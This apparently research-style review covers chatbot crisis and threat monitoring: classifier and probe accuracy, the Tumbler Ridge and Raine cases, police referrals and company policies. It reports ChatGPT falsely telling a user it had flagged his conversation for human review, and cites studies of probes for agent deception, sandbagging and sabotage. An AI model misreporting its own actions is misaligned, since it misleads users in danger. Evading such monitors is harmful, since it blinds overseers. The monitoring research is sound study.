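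The study also tested OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for prohibited content rather than crises as such. On Verily's messages, it raised one false alarm and missed 523 crises. Its projected PPV was higher than the Verily filter's, so a company that aims only for correct flags could choose a tool that misses most of the people in danger. The results by type are a rare measure of how well a misuse classifier detects problems outside its purpose. The tool flagged 92% of the messages about violence towards others and 68% of those about suicide, both of which its rules cover, but only 21% of those about psychosis and 10% of those about neglect.

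These were all single, simulated messages in English. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot from Slingshot AI, where four of the six researchers work. A language model judged each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians then read the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's existing safety classifier had missed.

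In the September batch, one positive judgment out of four was enough to flag a conversation. Of the 276 conversations that went to clinicians, 231 showed no risk, and the clinicians could not keep up with the volume. For December the researchers required three positive judgments, which sent 68 conversations to clinicians, 33 of them false alarms. The stricter rule seems to miss little of importance, since among the 318 September conversations that the model had judged positive only once or twice, the clinicians found none in which a user at risk had gone without crisis information.

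The researchers also had clinicians read 600 random conversations without knowing which ones the model had flagged. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The model had flagged all six along with five others, so 6 of its 11 flags (55%) were right, close to Verily's projection of 56% at the same prevalence of 1%. But with only six cases, the true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. Ash's users also come to talk about their mental health. If the model had the same error rates in a general chatbot with one case in 10,000 conversations, just over 1% of its flags would again be correct.

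Real conversations revealed a weakness in the safety classifier that single messages could not. One user had set up a private code in which shapes stood for self-harm and colours for the level of risk. When the user later wrote only in the code, the classifier missed it, but the chatbot used the meanings given earlier and offered crisis resources. Long conversations don't always help detection, though. *InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) tested four general chatbots on 17 scripted conversations with exhausted family carers, some of whom hinted at a crisis indirectly. The chatbots' crisis-detection scores ranged from 12% to 45%. The test was small and came from a company that sells a product for carers. It also measured the chatbots' own replies, so it provides little evidence about a separate monitor.

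### Probes on unfamiliar material

Interpretability probes have a more serious problem with unfamiliar material, because engineers have to train them on examples and cannot just describe what they should detect. Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They then tested the probes on requests placed among whole code repositories, which the training had not covered.

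| Test material | Simple linear probe | Google's selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding prompts wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attack requests over several turns missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |

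The linear probe looked adequate on short prompts but was useless on long ones. The selected probe was also trained without long prompts, but unlike the linear probe, it does not average over the whole text. Engineers can therefore fix a weakness like this if they think to test for it.

The second row matters for fairness because the probes flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as everyday coding. A security student is therefore much more likely than other users to have a stranger read their conversation, which a single figure for specificity does not show.

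Deception is harder to define than a request for malware, and deception probes vary more. Researchers usually score them by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect probe scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a model the same factual statements with an instruction to pretend to be either honest or deceptive, and trained a probe to detect which instruction the model had been given. They tested the probe on ten collections of honest and deceptive replies.

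The probe's average AUC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game whose instructions tell the model to lie, but 0.374, worse than guessing, on questions that pressured the model to contradict facts it had learned. Probes trained on part of each collection scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten collections. Earlier studies that Natarajan and colleagues cite had found that similar probes flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive.

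*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes one way a probe can score worse than guessing. If engineers train a probe only on tasks where the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer is always the answer the task calls for, so the training data can't show which of the two the probe has learned to detect. When a task calls for a lie, a probe that has learned to detect the answer the task calls for will score the lie as true.

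A model's activations often contain the information a better probe would need. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on role-played deception. It scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two tests about concealing insider trading, and 0.606 on one in which the model deliberately did badly at a task. Probes trained on those tests scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using the same model's activations. The first probe had apparently relied on surface features of the role-play.

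An excellent AUC does not guarantee usable flags. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979. The probe caught 57% of cases of falsification when its threshold was set to flag 2% of innocent turns, and 19% when it was set to flag 1%. Over a million innocent turns, those settings would produce 20,000 and 10,000 false flags.

More training data may narrow these gaps. *Telling FIBS* (2026) used about 153,000 examples to train probes for sabotage by agents. At a 1% false-positive rate, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after sabotage began than a language model monitoring the agent did, by at least 25 percentage points on one large model. Adding data was still improving the probes at the full size of the dataset, though they performed far worse on small models. These results support using probes to detect what they were trained to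 detect, but they don't show whether a probe's score is reliable for anything else.

If a malware probe gives a high score to a conversation about suicide, the score means only that the model's activations resembled those in the malware examples. Nobody has measured the probe's sensitivity or specificity for suicide, so its positive predictive value for suicide can't be calculated. A high score may justify reading the conversation, but the operator should base any further action on what the user wrote.

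Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds that a probe's score means little until one knows how much the text alone gives away. Garg measures this "floor" with a simple classifier that counts words or fragments of words, and then calculates how much of the remaining room the probe fills:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Some probes for whether a statement is true do well by this measure. One set, trained on comparisons of numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, had an accuracy of 0.97. The floor was 0.49 and the ceiling was 1, so the set achieved 94% of the possible improvement over the floor. Testing a probe on the number comparisons themselves showed little, because word counts alone reached an accuracy of at least 0.97 there.

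### What probes reveal about users

A model's activations can also contain information about the person typing. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had language models write thousands of chats as users of a given age, sex, education or social class. They fed each chat to Meta's Llama 2, followed by the words "I think the age of this user is", or the equivalent for another attribute. Probes on the activations at that point identified the attribute with 94% to 98% accuracy.

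Nineteen people then saw the readings live. After six turns, the probes were right about age, sex and education 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, they were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). Five participants were uncomfortable seeing what the system had inferred, and seven worried about privacy, although several were glad to know. One man saw that the model had classified him as a woman, which explained why it kept suggesting dresses.

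Garg found that word counts alone identified the attributes in the simulated chats with 92% to 98% accuracy, so the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model forms its own representation of the user. Chen and colleagues have better evidence that it does. When they altered the activations to represent a poorer user, the model stopped mentioning direct flights to Hawaii and claimed there were none. Garg's result also means that a company could guess these attributes from the text without a probe, so whether the model represents them hardly matters for privacy.

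Ordinary conversations reveal less about the user. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used about 34,500 conversations by people who had reported their own age, sex, education and other details. It scored probes for these details by macro F1, which combines sensitivity and PPV and averages the result over the groups, with 100 as a perfect score. The best probes reached about 40 when choosing among all the groups and about 70 when choosing between two groups of equal size. However, many participants had set topics or opening lines, and the probes saw one conversation at a time, so a company with months of someone's chats might do better.

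These findings are now what the Bioethics Commission calls "anticipatable." A company that stores activations to improve its malware probe also holds data that someone could later use to estimate users' age or sex, even if the company has never tried to.

Age is the attribute most likely to create a duty, because companies and legislators give children extra protection. Here too, a low base rate would make most flags wrong. If one user in 20 were a child and an age probe had a sensitivity and specificity of 78%, only about 16% of the users it flagged as children would be children. That might justify replying more cautiously, but it would not justify telling a parent or demanding identity documents from everyone the probe flagged.

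## Cases in which a chatbot company flagged a user

Tests can measure how often a monitor's flags are correct, but not how a company responds to them. Companies' responses have become public in only a handful of cases, mostly through lawsuits and police reports. In three of these cases, people died after the company alerted no one. In two, the company called the police about someone who had done nothing more than type messages to a chatbot.

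### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had been describing scenes of gun violence. In a February 2026 letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote that human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage rules and whether to refer the account to the police (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but told nobody, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

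In June 2025, OpenAI's reviewers were already deciding whether to make a referral, so danger to others was part of what they had to look for. Any danger that remained after the ban was therefore not an incidental finding, although a company might call it one because a ban completes the enforcement of account rules.

Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI's system for spotting people who return after a ban missed her, and the company discovered the account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. She injured 27 others.

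Sixteen days later, O'Leary wrote to the minister that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of returning users and periodic checks of the automated systems' thresholds.

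The attack came eight months after the ban, so the danger was not imminent in the ordinary sense when the reviewers saw the conversations. OpenAI kept the word "imminent" in its criteria but now says the same conversations would qualify. It must therefore be giving more weight to how serious the violence is and less to whether a date is set. This means more people who describe violence but never commit it will meet the criteria.

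O'Leary says that OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months ago", which suggests that the change began before the attack. A company that lowers its threshold could apply the new one to accounts it has already banned. Doing so might have brought this account back to a reviewer in time, and it would intrude little further on users' privacy because staff have already read those conversations.

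In June 2025, OpenAI also had options short of contacting the police. It could have restricted the account and kept monitoring it, whereas after the ban it could no longer see what she was doing, and she later came back unnoticed. It could have offered her a crisis service or, if it had known whom to contact, told a parent. But none of these options would have let anyone check whether she had access to guns, as the police could have.

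Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in an open letter dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient", and the federal AI minister thought OpenAI's promised changes did not go far enough (The Next Web, *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police*, 2026).

### What OpenAI admits and what the plaintiffs allege

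In March, the mother of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who suffered a severe brain injury in the attack, sued OpenAI in British Columbia. In April, victims' families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, including one on Maya's behalf. Thirty more plaintiffs sued on 2 September, including pupils, teachers and a principal who had been at the school. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the premier blamed the new suits on OpenAI walking away from mediation.

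The provincial government sued OpenAI later that month. According to the Korean lawyer 정 (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, it wants OpenAI to repay the public costs of the disaster and a court to order changes to how the company handles conversations that suggest a risk of violence.

The plaintiffs mainly claim that OpenAI was negligent in not telling the police, and that ChatGPT, particularly the GPT-4o model, was a defective product that accepted and reinforced a user's violent thoughts. The product defect claim does not depend on whether OpenAI monitored its users.

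| Issue | What OpenAI admits | What plaintiffs allege or journalists report | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers saw | Its system flagged the account, and staff reviewed it | Investigators found a credible threat of gun violence against real people | It identified no credible and imminent planning |
| Who decided against a referral | The company did not contact the police | Some staff urged a report and their superiors overruled them; the September plaintiffs blame the public-relations side of the company | The executive they name was not involved, and public relations played no part |
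| How ChatGPT replied | It has not clearly denied the disputed replies | ChatGPT encouraged her and advised her on getting round its safeguards | It turned down over 1,800 of her requests and urged her over 500 times to seek professional help |

The evidence that superiors overruled their staff is stronger than the evidence about who did it. According to The Next Web's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations, and some saw signs of an imminent risk and recommended calling the police. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet a "higher threshold".

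The September plaintiffs also allege that the decision came from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone who reported to him, and that Altman ratified it. They plead this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims they cannot yet prove. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In that statement, he did not say whether some reviewers wanted to call the police.

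If the reviewers disagreed, that would not prove negligence, since reviewers often disagree about hard cases. But it would still matter to a court. If an employee had seen the flag and concluded that the threat was credible, the company would struggle to argue that nobody had recognised the danger.

The refusal count helps OpenAI against the claim that its product was defective, but it may hurt the company on the claim that it failed to warn. Each refusal means the software detected a problem with a request, so a jury could reasonably ask why 1,800 refusals did not lead to another human review, especially if many came after the ban. The totals combine the two accounts.

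OpenAI also disputes the claim that updates in autumn 2025 made violent material easier to get. It says that after a series of safer replies, the user complained about the new version, wrote that she would switch to another AI model, and cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, the stricter replies limited misuse of ChatGPT but did not protect anyone from her, and they left OpenAI with fewer of her conversations to monitor.

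### Where the lawsuits stand

OpenAI's first defence is that the cases belong in Canada. Under a doctrine called *forum non conveniens*, an American court can dismiss a case it has the power to hear if a foreign court is a much better place for it. According to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI argues that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials who would have to testify are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel them to appear. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports dozens of motions to dismiss by mid-September.

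The list of witnesses suggests that OpenAI will argue that other institutions knew of the danger and could have acted. The evidence for that is in Canada, but the evidence about who decided against a referral is presumably in San Francisco. OpenAI also argued that British Columbia's interests outweigh California's, but that argument became less persuasive once the province itself sued in California.

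The company also argues that it had no duty to warn anyone. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that it filed this argument weeks before an unredacted version became public on 7 December. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's denial that it has the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. The company is trying to prevent *Tarasoff* from being applied to chatbots, and the lack of an identifiable victim may be its strongest argument. O'Leary's explanation of the new criteria implies that the user had not set out a target, means and timing in June 2025.

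But OpenAI cannot win merely by showing that it followed its own rules. As 정 points out, a conversation can fall below a company's internal threshold and still trigger a legal duty, because a court may find the threshold too high.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley appears to have decided neither argument yet. In her order of 3 December, she refused a request by OpenAI and Altman to keep the chat logs quoted in the court papers sealed, allowing only narrow redactions such as instructions for making weapons. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she found a blanket request "particularly inappropriate" when the media had already published so much. She described ChatGPT's response to someone who "identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues" as a central issue.

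The order also bears on whether companies may voluntarily give conversations to the police. Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. A ruling about sealing does not settle the question for other courts, but if they agree, a chatbot company will not be able to cite that Act as its reason for not reporting a conversation.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the case, which may clarify what its staff knew. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that OpenAI is contesting the order.

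### Flags that no person acted on

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. According to their complaint, 23 of those flags had a confidence score above 90%, yet no one at the company stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. *Gavalas v. Google* involves 38 alleged flags, about one a day for five weeks. Google says its chatbot, Gemini, repeatedly referred the user to a crisis hotline.

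OpenAI accepts that its staff read Van Rootselaar's conversations in the Tumbler Ridge case, but the number of flags in the Raine and Gavalas cases, even if large, does not show that any employee read theirs. The count also does not show how incidental the findings were. A self-harm classifier is meant to flag suicidal users, although a company may have built it to control the chatbot's replies rather than to find people who need help. If some of Google's flags came from a tool built to detect another kind of content, any suicide risk it picked up was incidental.

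The complaints alone don't show why the flags led to no human action. The flags may have changed only the chatbot's next reply and never reached a list that staff read. OpenAI's policy may also have contributed, since in August 2025 the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, and a reviewer who found one would have had few people to tell. Or the software may have scored each message separately, so that the three-hundredth flag looked no more urgent than the first.

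The practice of scoring each message separately would be the easiest of these problems to fix. Software can count the flags on an account with very little computation and send the account to a reviewer when the count passes a limit. At five minutes each, a reviewer could have read Raine's 23 highest-scoring messages in about two hours. A novelist's account would sometimes pass the limit too, but this would only prompt a review, and the reviewer could close the case.

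Police are a poor first choice when the danger is to the user, and both companies had gentler options. Cheon and colleagues distinguish referrals to the authorities from alerts that mainly lead to care, which go to guardians, crisis services or contacts chosen by the user. OpenAI introduced alerts to parents only after Raine's death. For an adult, a company could ask in advance for a trusted contact, or have a trained counsellor join the chat. If the allegations are true, the case for a duty to act was in one respect stronger here than at Tumbler Ridge, because the companies might have been able to act effectively without telling the state anything.

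The companies' replies also show the limits of an automatic response. The companies say their chatbots repeatedly referred these users to help, but both men died. When earlier crisis messages have had no effect, sending another is unlikely to count as a rescue.

### When Anthropic called the police

Anthropic, by contrast, has reported users to the authorities at least twice. In one case, a 30-year-old woman in Florida told Claude, the company's chatbot, at 5:10 a.m. on 26 September 2026 that she was going to "shoot up" the local sheriff's office "right … now". About 20 hours later she wrote that she had got a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) cites the arrest report for these details. Anthropic's automated system flagged the messages, and reviewers read them and contacted the authorities.

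Deputies arrested her at home without incident. She told them she uses AI like a "diary". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that court records show a felony charge of making a written threat, filed on 30 September, and an arraignment set for 2 November. The maximum penalty is 15 years in prison.

The other case began on a Friday afternoon in August, when a user told Claude that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and that his target was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, relies on a San Francisco Standard article about the police report. Anthropic banned the account and notified the city's police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told the newspaper that he had been joking, and by 4 September the police had not arrested him.

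Both findings were close to the monitor's purpose, since Anthropic screens for threatening content. In both cases a person read the messages before the company called anyone. The two users had also been more specific than Van Rootselaar apparently was in June 2025. Both gave a target and a weapon, and the woman also gave a time. Yet the conversations that led to eight murders did not meet the stricter test, so specific threats are an unreliable guide to who is dangerous.

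Nobody knows whether the two referrals prevented any harm. The woman may have been about to attack the sheriff's office, or she may have been venting in what she thought was a private conversation. Accounts of her arrest describe no preparation beyond the gun she mentioned. Calling the police was still defensible, because officers should check on someone who announces an immediate shooting and then mentions a new gun. There is a stronger objection to what happened after the call.

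Cheon and colleagues argue that using a conversation to punish someone needs a separate justification from passing it on to prevent harm. A visit from deputies and mental-health staff might have dealt with the danger without a felony charge. But Anthropic could not control that choice once it had made the referral, so it has to count possible prosecution among the harms of referring a user. If a mistaken referral does half as much harm as a justified one does good, more than a third of referrals must be correct for the good to outweigh the harm. The threshold was about 9% under the earlier assumption that a mistaken police visit does a tenth as much harm as a justified one does good.

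TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) explains that the Florida statute the woman is charged under covers threats made in a way that lets another person view them, but she was writing to a machine. If prosecutors argue that Anthropic's reviewers were the people who could view her words, the monitoring that discovered the crime will also have supplied part of it. The defence can answer that she did not expect a human reader, although the company's published policies warn users that it may share their data to prevent harm.

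In San Francisco, Anthropic was protecting its own staff, so it had a stronger motive to report than OpenAI, which would have been protecting strangers in Canada. It also had more options besides calling the police, since it could alert its security guards and keep the man out of its building. The gap of more than three days is hard to explain in an emergency, unless nobody read the message until after the weekend. A company that relies on human review before a referral needs reviewers working on Saturdays, which is when the woman in Florida wrote her first threat.

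### What the known cases leave out

All five cases became public because someone died, the police made an arrest or a reporter obtained a police report. There are certainly others. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office*, counts the woman's conversation as at least the third such conversation to reach police since August. The public rarely hears about cases in which a reviewer correctly dismissed a flag, a crisis message helped a user, or an officer checked on a user and found nothing wrong.

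Without those cases, we can tell from Tumbler Ridge that the threshold was too high for one user, but not where it should have been. Suppose OpenAI had banned five similar accounts that year. Referring all five to the police would have been well worth it for a chance to prevent the attack. If it had banned 5,000, the same rule would have referred 4,999 other people to the police, some of them teenagers writing fiction. The right policy depends on how many similar accounts OpenAI banned, and the lawsuits concern only one account.

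Successful referrals are especially hard to count. If police stop an attack early enough, the user who planned it has done nothing but write, just like a user who never had a plan. Investigators can sometimes tell the two apart, for instance by finding weapons and a list of names, but the company learns what they found only if the police report back.

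## Company records and policies on crises and threats

Companies hold records that would show how common such cases are, but they have published little from them. The two most informative figures come from OpenAI, one on suicide and one on violence.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026, so if the share has not changed, that is about 1.5 million people a week. On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

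### Why the two figures cannot be compared

The two figures measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the company ignores almost everyone in danger. The first covers people who may harm themselves, and the second counts reports of possible violence, usually towards others. OpenAI had said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police. The first figure also covers a week, while the second covers a quarter. Many of the people in one week's 0.15% probably appear again the next week, so multiplying by 13 would count them repeatedly.

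The suicide figure is also uncertain. OpenAI called it an initial analysis that might change materially, and acknowledged in a footnote that detecting a useful share of real cases means tolerating some false positives. It did not give the error rate, and even a small one can greatly distort an estimate of something this rare. For example, OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 2,000 would produce that figure even if no user were suicidal. OpenAI may have corrected for such mistakes, but it did not explain how. The true number could also be higher if the classifier misses people who write indirectly.

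The referral figure is firmer because it is a count of real decisions, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how many accounts reviewers considered. Two hundred referrals would suggest a low threshold if there were 400 serious cases, but a high one if there were 40,000. Rijo points out that OpenAI did not name the countries or agencies involved, give figures for earlier quarters, or say how many referrals led to arrests.

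OpenAI wrote that the referrals are "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT that he meant to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer, and the FBI told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His detention must therefore have begun around 20 June, so OpenAI's best example of its third-quarter referrals probably dates from the second quarter. His lawyer denies his guilt and complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

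OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. It has not committed to publishing error rates or the outcomes of referrals. The outcomes would be more valuable than the error rates, even if they covered only a random sample of 50 referrals.

### Crisis lines, parents and chosen contacts

When a user is in danger of suicide, ChatGPT usually responds automatically by giving the number of a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the UK, and encouraging the user to talk to someone. Nobody else learns of the conversation. OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that ChatGPT might give the right number when a user first mentions suicide but, after many more messages, give an answer that breaks its own safety rules.

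OpenAI has since tried to make ChatGPT remember warning signs. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes a model writes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own tests across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so 39% could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 70% to about 97%.

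These summaries make it harder for OpenAI to argue that it did not know about a user's state of mind. Unlike a classifier's numerical score, a summary is a written note that a particular user may be in danger. It can exist without any employee having read it, so it may not amount to actual knowledge. But a court that accepted constructive knowledge would probably ask why no one had read it.

OpenAI has two other ways to alert someone the user knows. It uses both software and a trained reviewer to decide when to alert parents to a teenager's acute distress. Since July 2026, it has also told parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). For adults, OpenAI launched Trusted Contact on 7 May 2026, according to *When the Chat Window Watches Back*. The user picks a friend,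 parent or partner in advance. If the software detects possible self-harm, a small team of employees reads the conversation before OpenAI alerts that person.

Trusted Contact handles consent better than anything else OpenAI offers, because the user has agreed to let a specific person know about a specific kind of danger. It doesn't help people who never set it up, who are likely to include some of the loneliest users.

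### Why OpenAI does not call the police about suicide

In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". Privacy alone is a weak reason, because a conversation about killing someone else is just as private. Cheon and colleagues give a better reason, citing research which found that fear of forced intervention can lead patients to hide suicidal thoughts from their clinicians. A company that sent police to suicidal users might therefore learn of fewer such users.

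OpenAI's present policy is less clear than it should be. The 2025 statement included the word "currently". In April 2026 OpenAI wrote that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks to others, but did not say whether it refers self-harm cases. Its privacy policy still allows it to share information with governments to protect the safety of users. Most likely, OpenAI still does not call the police about suicide but has kept the right to do so.

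A complete ban would be hard to defend. If a user writes that they have already taken an overdose and then stops replying, an ambulance might save them when a crisis number could not. OpenAI could make an exception for attempts already under way and ask for medical help rather than police where the local emergency service allows it. The exception would cover few people, so it should not deter many others from speaking openly.

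### Testers who posed as teenagers in crisis

In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and features for users aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT that summer, and it reran the same prompts after the launch. It used more than 4,000 prompts in all.

The alerts to parents mostly failed. In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old on a new account linked to a parent and spent 15 minutes writing about harming herself. On another account, a tester wrote for half an hour and mentioned needing a plan to end her life. Neither conversation produced an alert, nor did an hour of talk about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*,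 testers discussed such subjects explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts, and none produced an alert. Alerts came only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. Several prompts can belong to one conversation, and one alert may be enough for all of them, so two alerts from 450 prompts does not mean the system missed 448 emergencies. The lack of alerts on the new accounts is more damaging than the low total.

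The institute suspects that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. That design is defensible, because a single shocking message from a teenager may be a joke or a test of the software, while weeks of similar messages are better evidence. But a teenager in crisis may have just opened an account and have no history. A better rule would send the conversation to a reviewer after either a long history of such messages or one sufficiently explicit message.

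Alternatively, the alerts may have been slow because a person has to approve them. If a child is in immediate danger, an alert that reaches the parent the next morning may be too late to help.

The automatic response did better than the alerts, though still not well. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis help in more than a quarter of the cases where the institute thought it should. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported that 91% of its model's responses met its standards in a difficult test on suicide and self-harm. The two tests used different prompts and standards, so the gap does not show that ChatGPT got worse. Outside testing is still useful, because OpenAI wrote both the rules and the test in its own evaluation. The institute itself gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, though it says it has full editorial independence.

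Some teenagers never reach the system. Accounts that testers had registered as adults stayed in adult mode for days, even after the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) quotes the institute's director, Tom Siegel, recommending that teenagers not use it for now. Parents who allow it anyway cannot take the absence of an alert as evidence that a child is well.

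### Who reads the flags

Parental alerts, Trusted Contact and police referrals all depend on people reading conversations. In 2025 OpenAI said that "a small team" reviewed threats against others. According to the Pulitzer Center's account of the company's overstretched reviewers, a woman called Sarah used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living.

If OpenAI had someone spend five minutes on each of the 1.5 million users a week who may be suicidal, the work would take roughly 125,000 hours, or more than 3,100 people working 40 hours a week. A legal duty to review every case is therefore unrealistic, at least for now. Reviewing only the most serious 1% would take about 31 people, which a company with a billion users can easily afford. A shortage of reviewers is therefore a poor excuse for leaving the most serious flags unread, provided that software can rank them reliably.

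The problems reviewers look for have also changed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that one of the first signs of trouble came in March 2025, when Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At that time the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child abuse material, but not yet for self-harm or distress. OpenAI learned of the problem from the emails, even though it had the conversations and the software to search them.

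Users can also be wrong about whether anyone is reading their conversations. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analyses more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT had persuaded over nearly a month that the fate of the world was in his hands. When Brooks realised what had happened and wanted to report it, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation for review inside OpenAI and that his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag. Adler, a former OpenAI employee, found that both claims were false. A suicidal user who received the same assurance might wait for help that was not coming. Whatever else a company owes its users, it should stop its chatbot from falsely claiming to have alerted someone, which it can do without monitoring anyone.

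### What six companies tell their users

Users can learn in advance what would lead a company to call the police only from its published policies. Cheon and colleagues read 27 documents, collected in October 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. They considered only referrals that a company makes without a government request, and excluded legally required reports of child sexual abuse material.

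Cheon and colleagues start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, which holds that information should move according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Cheon and colleagues divide a referral into five stages (the conversation, detection, review, the referral itself and later use by the authorities) and ask for a new justification whenever the recipient, the information or the purpose changes.

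One proposal sets out eight criteria for referrals, based on American rules on health privacy, stored messages and therapists, and grades them by strength. A referral that fails a *required* criterion cannot be justified. One that fails a *presumptive* criterion needs a narrow exception that the company published beforehand. A *recommended* criterion adds protection, but a referral can be justified without it.

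| Criterion | Strength | What the companies' documents disclose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The harm is a serious one to life or physical safety | Required | Only OpenAI limits referrals to such harm |
| 2. The harm is imminent | Presumptive | Only OpenAI limits referrals to imminent risks |
| 3. The person, place or group at risk is identifiable | Presumptive | No company requires this |
| 4. The decision rests on facts in the conversation, a person reviews it, and the company publishes the deciding factors | Required | OpenAI discloses the first two, and no company publishes the factors |
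| 5. Only risks to others go to the police | Recommended | Only OpenAI limits police referrals in this way |
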